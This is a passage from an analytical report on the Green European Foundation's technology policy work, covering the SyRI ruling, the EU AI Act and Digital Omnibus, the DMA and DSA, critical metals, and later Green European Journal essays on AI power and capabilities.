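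| Ban the use of the two individuals' data | Not considered, since their claims were inadmissible |

In its announcement, GEF says the court "ordered the immediate halt of SyRI". Strictly, the court declared the rules non-binding for the organisations that won the case and the people they represent. One of those organisations, Privacy First, represents everybody in the Netherlands, so the practical difference is small.

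Under the SyRI ruling, governments may still link files and use risk profiles to choose whom to inspect. The judges accepted that earlier Dutch rulings had allowed this with limited data and objective criteria. They also said that using such a system only in poor districts is not always disproportionate, and they did not decide whether SyRI broke the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. The judgment therefore supports the charter's demand for algorithms that people can check, but only partly supports its warning about class injustice. A government could publish its risk model, use less data, pay for independent review, and still look for fraud mainly among the poor.

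Protecting individual privacy is also the wrong way to address some of the harm. If a district gets a reputation for fraud, that affects even residents who never had a risk report written about them. *Future-proofing the city*, an introduction to a collection of academic articles, similarly argues that EU law does too little about the collective harms of AI and biometric technology.

### Surveillance in the pandemic

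On 19 and 20 June 2020, GEF and the Green Economics Institute held a webinar on technology in the pandemic, and one of its four sessions was about surveillance. According to GEF's *Public Values and Technology in the Corona Crisis* (2020), participants were to discuss whether the crisis would take surveillance of citizens and workers "to new heights", whether they could and should resist this, and what local politicians could do. The speakers on the day of that session were Richard Wouters and Maria Madi, a specialist in the digital economy.

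The statistical case for surveillance is stronger in an epidemic than in a search for terrorists. Infections are common, so a warning is more likely to be right, and a person who gets a false one may lose a few days at home. The greater danger is that the monitoring continues after the emergency ends. A government can limit this by collecting little data, setting an end date in law and deleting what it collects. Local politicians have little control over a national tracing app, but a city can decide not to monitor its own staff when they work from home.

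### The law at the end of 2026

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses of AI since 2 February 2025, including "social scoring". The ban covers systems that rate people over time by their social behaviour or personal characteristics, but only if the rating leads to bad treatment that either takes place in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from, or is unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did. A city that used AI to move people down the housing list for returning library books late would probably break the law on both counts. A benefits office that used benefits data to choose which claims to check probably would not break it.

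The Act also bans using AI to predict that somebody will commit a crime based solely on a profile or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. Some scoring systems are not legally AI, because the Act does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. If SyRI was the simple decision tree that the government described, it might have fallen outside the Act.

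Police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and specific victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to act against an imminent threat to life or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each use needs a basis in national law and prior approval from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, police may start first but must request approval within 24 hours.

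These are fairly strict conditions for each search. But to find one missing child, the system must scan every face that passes the camera, and the city must already have cameras in place. The ban also does not cover searches of recorded footage, for which the Act has looser rules.

Many systems for deciding who gets a benefit, or who must pay one back, are legal but "high-risk". Their makers and users will have duties on data quality, documentation and human oversight. These were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act – Implementation timeline* (2025, updated by its research service in October 2026). One reason was that the technical standards were late.

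The delay is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package the Commission proposed in November 2025 to simplify EU digital law. The part on AI became law after Parliament approved it in June 2026 and the Council, which represents national governments, gave final approval later that month, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The new law keeps the existing bans and adds one on "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act: EP approves simplification measures* (2026). The new prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels mainly bought time. People whose benefits depend on a high-risk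 system must wait another 16 months for the Act's new protections.

The part on data protection is not yet law. The Commission wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that data would not necessarily count as personal just because somebody could use it to identify a person. In citizen scoring, a contractor that held only coded records could then argue that the GDPR did not apply to it. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that national governments rejected the change in the position they agreed on 21 October 2026. The EU's data protection authorities had also opposed it.

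But governments did agree to let organisations use sensitive personal data to develop and run AI systems, with added safeguards. Rudl, writing for the German digital rights site netzpolitik.org, criticised their position as weakening data protection (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The governments also want to make it simpler for organisations to deal with "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times (*New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

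Such requests are often the only way for people to find out what an organisation knows about them. Uber drivers have used them to defend their rights as workers. In November, Turki (2026) reported on netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* page that a European Trade Union Institute study had concluded the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Negotiations on the final text can start only when Parliament has agreed its position, which it had not done by late October.

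## What came of the Charter, and what has the foundation published on technology since?

The clearest result of the Charter is *On smart cities*, a resolution that the European Green Party adopted at its council of 25–29 May 2021. The party names the Charter as its inspiration in the first footnote. It kept the Charter's six values unchanged, as well as the argument that engineers and managers should not decide about new technology alone. GEF wrote the Charter mainly for local politicians, but the resolution also makes demands of the EU, which can regulate a company like Google in ways that no city council can.

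### The demands on large technology companies

A company that owns a messaging app, a video site and a map can combine data from all three into a profile of the same person. A rival that only makes maps cannot build such a profile, so it earns less from advertising even if its map is better. The European Greens therefore wanted the EU to ban the sharing of personal data between services.

They also wanted all communication platforms to be interoperable, so that users of different apps could exchange messages. Most people choose the app their friends already use. If a new app has one million users and an old one has a hundred million, few people will pick the new one, however good it is. Once the two apps exchange messages, users of either can reach 101 million people, and the new one can compete on privacy or design.

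A ban on personalised advertising and on the trade in personal data would remove much of the profit from tracking people. Open data duties would cover information that nobody can trace to a person, which the European Greens consider a commons. For instance, a scooter company that operates with a city's support might have to publish how many trips start in each district, so that planners and competitors could use the figures. The European Greens also wanted such duties for companies at EU level, but did not specify which companies or what data.

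Finally, they wanted cities to work with citizens and other democratic governments on public digital infrastructure. A city with a public alternative can refuse a supplier's terms.

### What EU law requires

The Commission proposed the Digital Markets Act (DMA) and the Digital Services Act (DSA) on 15 December 2020, five months before the resolution. The European Greens cite a Greens/EFA group press release from that day welcoming a "first step" against the internet giants. Neither GEF nor the resolution caused the two acts. The DMA grew largely out of slow competition cases against companies such as Google, and the DSA out of concern about illegal content online.

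Both became law in 2022. The DMA applies to "gatekeepers", companies so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers, such as Alphabet, Apple and Meta. The DSA covers online services more generally, with extra duties for platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

| Green demand in 2021 | What the two laws require |
|---|---|
| No sharing of personal data between services | Gatekeepers need a user's consent to combine personal data from different services (DMA) |
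| Interoperability for all communication platforms | Gatekeepers' messaging apps must connect with rivals that ask for it (DMA) |
| No personalised advertising | Platforms may not target adverts at minors by profiling them, or at anyone by profiling that uses sensitive data such as health or religion (DSA) |
| Open data duties for companies | Gatekeepers must share search data with rival search engines (DMA); very large platforms must give approved researchers access to data (DSA) |
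| Public digital infrastructure | Nothing |

A consent requirement is weaker than a ban, because a company can make refusal unattractive. Meta gave users of Facebook and Instagram a choice between personalised adverts and a paid subscription. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million under the DMA for not offering an equivalent version that used less of users' data.

On interoperability, the DMA has one advantage over the resolution. It binds only gatekeepers, and in stages: messages between two people first, group chats after two years and calls after four. Signal, a small encrypted messenger run by a non-profit, did not want to connect with WhatsApp because it feared for its users' privacy. Under the DMA it could refuse, whereas a rule for all platforms would have forced it to connect. If the aim is to reduce the power of the largest companies, it makes sense to exempt their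 small rivals.

Green politicians can claim some credit for the DSA's limits on advertising. The Commission had proposed only more transparency, and Parliament pushed for the bans after MEPs from several groups, including Greens, campaigned against tracking. But a shop may still target adults with ads based on what they bought last week, so the result is far from what the party wanted.

### Costs, innovation and free services

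Companies object that such rules are expensive, slow innovation and threaten services that people use for free. Advertising pays for most of these services, and it usually earns more when it is personalised. In late 2024 Meta charged €5.99 a month for ad-free Facebook on the web. For a family of four that would come to about €290 a year, which many households could not easily afford. Small firms would lose out too. A wedding photographer in Ghent, for example, wants to reach engaged couples in Ghent and cannot afford to advertise to everyone else. In 2024 Apple held back several new features from EU users and blamed the DMA.

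The European Greens answer that privacy-friendly, non-commercial and cooperative services deserve public support. They would also leave ordinary advertising legal. A cycling website can show every reader an advert for bicycles without knowing who they are. This works less well for a social network, where the page may contain only somebody's holiday photos. But advertisers would still need to advertise, and if a ban removed personalised adverts from every site at once, they could not move their money to a site that still had them. Free services would probably survive a ban with lower profits, though some would become worse or start charging. Whether a ban is worth it depends on how much people mind being tracked, but the Greens should admit that users would bear part of the burden.

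The case against interoperability is weaker. Interoperability takes engineers' time and can create security problems, but it also gives new companies a chance to compete, which is good for innovation.

### Metals for a Green and Digital Europe

GEF's next technology project covered the materials used in devices. GEF (2021) published a 32-page agenda for action on 22 September 2021. Wetenschappelijk Bureau GroenLinks led the project, and Richard Wouters again wrote the text. Foundations from Poland, the Czech Republic, Britain, Belgium, Finland and Spain supported it, and Cogito from Sweden contributed expertise. Hundreds of people from Europe and the global South took part in webinars, expert meetings and an online consultation between March and August 2021. GEF offers the text in eight languages besides English, twice as many as for the Charter.

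Solar panels, wind turbines, batteries and cables contain metals, and so do phones and data centres. GEF cites a European Commission estimate that by 2030, electric cars and energy storage alone could require 18 times as much lithium and five times as much cobalt in the EU as its whole economy used at the time of the estimate. Demand for rare earths, metals used in strong magnets, could grow tenfold by 2050. Data use doubles every two to three years, faster than devices and networks become more efficient. For most metals, the EU imports 75% to 100% of what it uses.

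The French edition, GEF's *Des métaux pour une Europe verte et numérique* (2021), gives several reasons why metals can run short. A new mine takes 5 to 20 years to build, so supply can lag behind demand. Ores also get poorer. Copper ore was 10–20% copper in the late nineteenth century and is now about 0.5%, so miners must dig up 200 tonnes of rock for a tonne of metal. Governments can also cut off exports. The EU got 98% of its rare earths from China, which had already restricted exports to put pressure on other countries. China did so again in April 2025, and some European car-part makers had to stop production lines.

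GEF's estimate that usable copper ore could run out within a century needs more caution, because it depends on mining continuing to grow by 3% a year. At that rate, mines would be producing about 19 times as much copper in a hundred years as they do today. Prices would probably rise and force people to use less long before then.

Recycling helps, but not soon enough. The EU recycled less than 1% of its rare earths. Recovering all the lithium it had used over the previous decade would not cover one year of car battery production in 2030. GEF concludes that Europeans must also use less. For example, if one shared electric car replaced five petrol or diesel cars, the EU would need half the lithium and cobalt forecast.

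The agenda contains 43 recommendations for the EU alone. Those on digital technology include:

- a right to repair phones and laptops, with affordable parts, public manuals and at least eight years of security updates;
- binding environmental standards for data centres;
- limits on the data that online films, games, adverts and connected devices use;
- software without unnecessary extras that slow down older devices;
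- design rules for cryptocurrencies, with a ban on trading those that break them;
- a standard measure of how much computing an AI model needs, which developers would have to publish;
- a ban on the trade in personal data, including personalised advertising.

In a shortage, the Commission could also ban the use of critical materials in non-essential products, such as gadgets and jewellery, to avoid delaying the energy transition.

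The figures support the recommendations on cars better than those on data. The lithium and cobalt estimates are for vehicles and energy storage. Smartphones, laptops and PCs account for only about 10% of neodymium use, one of the main rare earths. GEF also concedes in a footnote that watching films in higher definition does not immediately use more resources at most stages of streaming. Resource use rises later, when companies enlarge their networks to cope with peak traffic. Keeping a phone for five years instead of two would therefore save metal more reliably than watching films at lower quality.

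The agenda's most original idea is that saving data can serve both privacy and the environment, although the two conflict in a smart electricity grid. GEF cites a study for the Greens in the European Parliament that estimated that apps that track smartphone users cause 30 to 50 billion gigabytes of traffic and 5 to 14 million tonnes of CO2 a year. The traffic estimate seems high, since it comes to about 65 to 110 gigabytes for each of 450 million people, as much as 20 to 35 hours of high-definition film. Still, the case for a ban on tracking does not depend on the exact figure, because a ban would save some energy without reducing privacy.

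Some of what GEF proposed has since happened for other reasons. Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency, changed its design in 2022 and cut its electricity use by more than 99%, which suggests GEF's proposed rules were technically realistic. Since June 2025, EU law has required repairability ratings on new phones and at least five years of software updates after a model goes off sale. The EU's Critical Raw Materials Act of 2024 sets targets for mining, processing and recycling, but none for using less of these materials, which was GEF's main point.

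### After 2021

In January 2022 GEF began a three-year work programme, and a month later Russia invaded Ukraine. Digital technology was a small part of the programme. In its report for 2023, GEF mentions "technological and digital developments" once in a theme that also covered transport, energy, trade and food. GEF's 11 publications that year covered subjects ranging from home insulation to nuclear power. The network projects that Hubbard and colleagues describe for 2024 include work on NATO, a podcast about pacifism and a study of citizens' assemblies, but nothing on AI or data.

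In April 2026, GEF's *Publications* listed twenty titles from 2024 onwards, mostly on energy, housing, social policy, security and life without economic growth. None was about digital technology. Only one had a description that mentioned AI, an edition of the *Green European Journal* on arts and culture, where unregulated AI is listed among the pressures on artists. GEF appears to have run no project on AI and published no policy paper on it between 2022 and April 2026.

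It is strange that GEF dropped the subject just as AI became far more important to the public and to electricity grids. The war explains part of this, but GEF's reliance on its partners probably explains more. Wouters led both the smart city and the metals projects and then moved on to geopolitics. He co-wrote *New Idealism for a Disrupted Europe*, a security report in the 2026 list. No other partner seems to have taken his place on technology.

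One recent policy brief is close to GEF's earlier work on technology. It calls for Commission guidance on electricity network charges that reward households for shifting their consumption while protecting vulnerable people. GEF's 2020 smart grid webinar covered the same kind of flexibility, along with household privacy. GEF's description of the new brief mentions energy poverty but not privacy.

### AI in the Green European Journal

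GEF's editorially independent magazine, the Green European Journal, has continued to publish articles on technology. It lists nine on AI from April 2024 to January 2026. Their subjects include data centres in dry parts of Spain, workers' rights, and the AI Act's concessions to companies and police.

*Beyond AI Futurism* (Schwope and Schröder, 2025) makes the most general argument. Jonah Schwope works at the Berlin think tank Das Progressive Zentrum, and Lena Schröder at a technology assessment institute in Karlsruhe. They argue that a few large companies have persuaded governments to believe three myths: that society's worst problems have purely technical solutions, that nobody can stop or redirect technological progress, and that AI will one day be more intelligent than people. As a result, they say, governments accept monopolies and weaker regulation now because they expect the promised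 future.

Much of Schwope and Schröder's programme would have been familiar to the people who drafted the Charter. They want strict competition law, interoperability, open-source infrastructure and data that communities govern, and they cite a project in Barcelona as a model. They would also tie public funding to social and ecological goals, build public computing power and open models, and give civil society a say before governments buy AI systems. They argue that an AI system's environmental impact should be in proportion to its public value. This is a sensible principle, but applying it requires measuring both, and they leave the method to future work.

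Their claim that superhuman AI is a myth has held up poorly. They wrote in October 2025 that AI does not generate "genuinely novel ideas", but two results in mathematics are strong evidence that it does. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao discussed another result found with AI, which settled a long-standing problem in algebra. He thought it highly unlikely that brute force could have found it.

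AI has also begun to outdo experts at parts of AI research. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended research tasks to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and to 24 experts. The model used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempt at each task. No AI yet beats people at everything, but in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The forecasters could be wrong, but it is no longer reasonable to dismiss the possibility as a sales pitch.

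The other two parts of the argument hold up better. Even if AI can produce mathematical proofs, people still have to insulate houses, and governments can still decide who owns AI and what to use it for. Schwope and Schröder want people to treat AI as "normal technology", whose effects depend more on institutions than on the speed of innovation. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who coined the phrase, still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. But in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), written with Rishi Bommasani, they also call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

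If superhuman AI is possible, the case against concentrated power becomes stronger, because its owners would have far more power than today's platforms. But the programme would then have a serious gap, because Schwope and Schröder propose nothing to help people keep control of an AI system more capable than its supervisors.

In July 2026 the journalist Karen Hao gave the Green European Journal an interview about the power of AI companies, according to the Journal's *AI Race* page. In Giussani's *Toppling the AI Empire*, she compares these companies to empires, arguing that they take data and creative work that is not theirs, exploit labour, control knowledge by funding most AI researchers, and claim a mission to save humanity. The comparison fits a novelist whose books a company used for training without asking her, but it fits less well for users, who mostly chose the product and can stop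 using it.

Hao says that AI's present course is not inevitable, because people at OpenAI set it through decisions such as building ever larger language models. That is true of how it began, but she also notes that Chinese open models are becoming more popular, including in the United States, so a change of mind at OpenAI would no longer be enough to change the whole industry's course.

She hopes Europe will offer a third way between the American and Chinese models, and warns that technological sovereignty should serve democracy and human rights rather than be a goal in itself. She counts stronger labour rights as a form of AI governance, and wants teachers, students and health workers to help decide how AI enters their work. She says people who can do without today's AI tools should boycott them, much as consumers put pressure on the fashion industry. She accepts that some people need these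 tools for their jobs and that there are too few alternatives, and wants governments to help create a market for better ones. Creating that market seems more promising than the boycott, since a ministry or a hospital can commit to a new supplier for years and give it the steady income it needs to grow.
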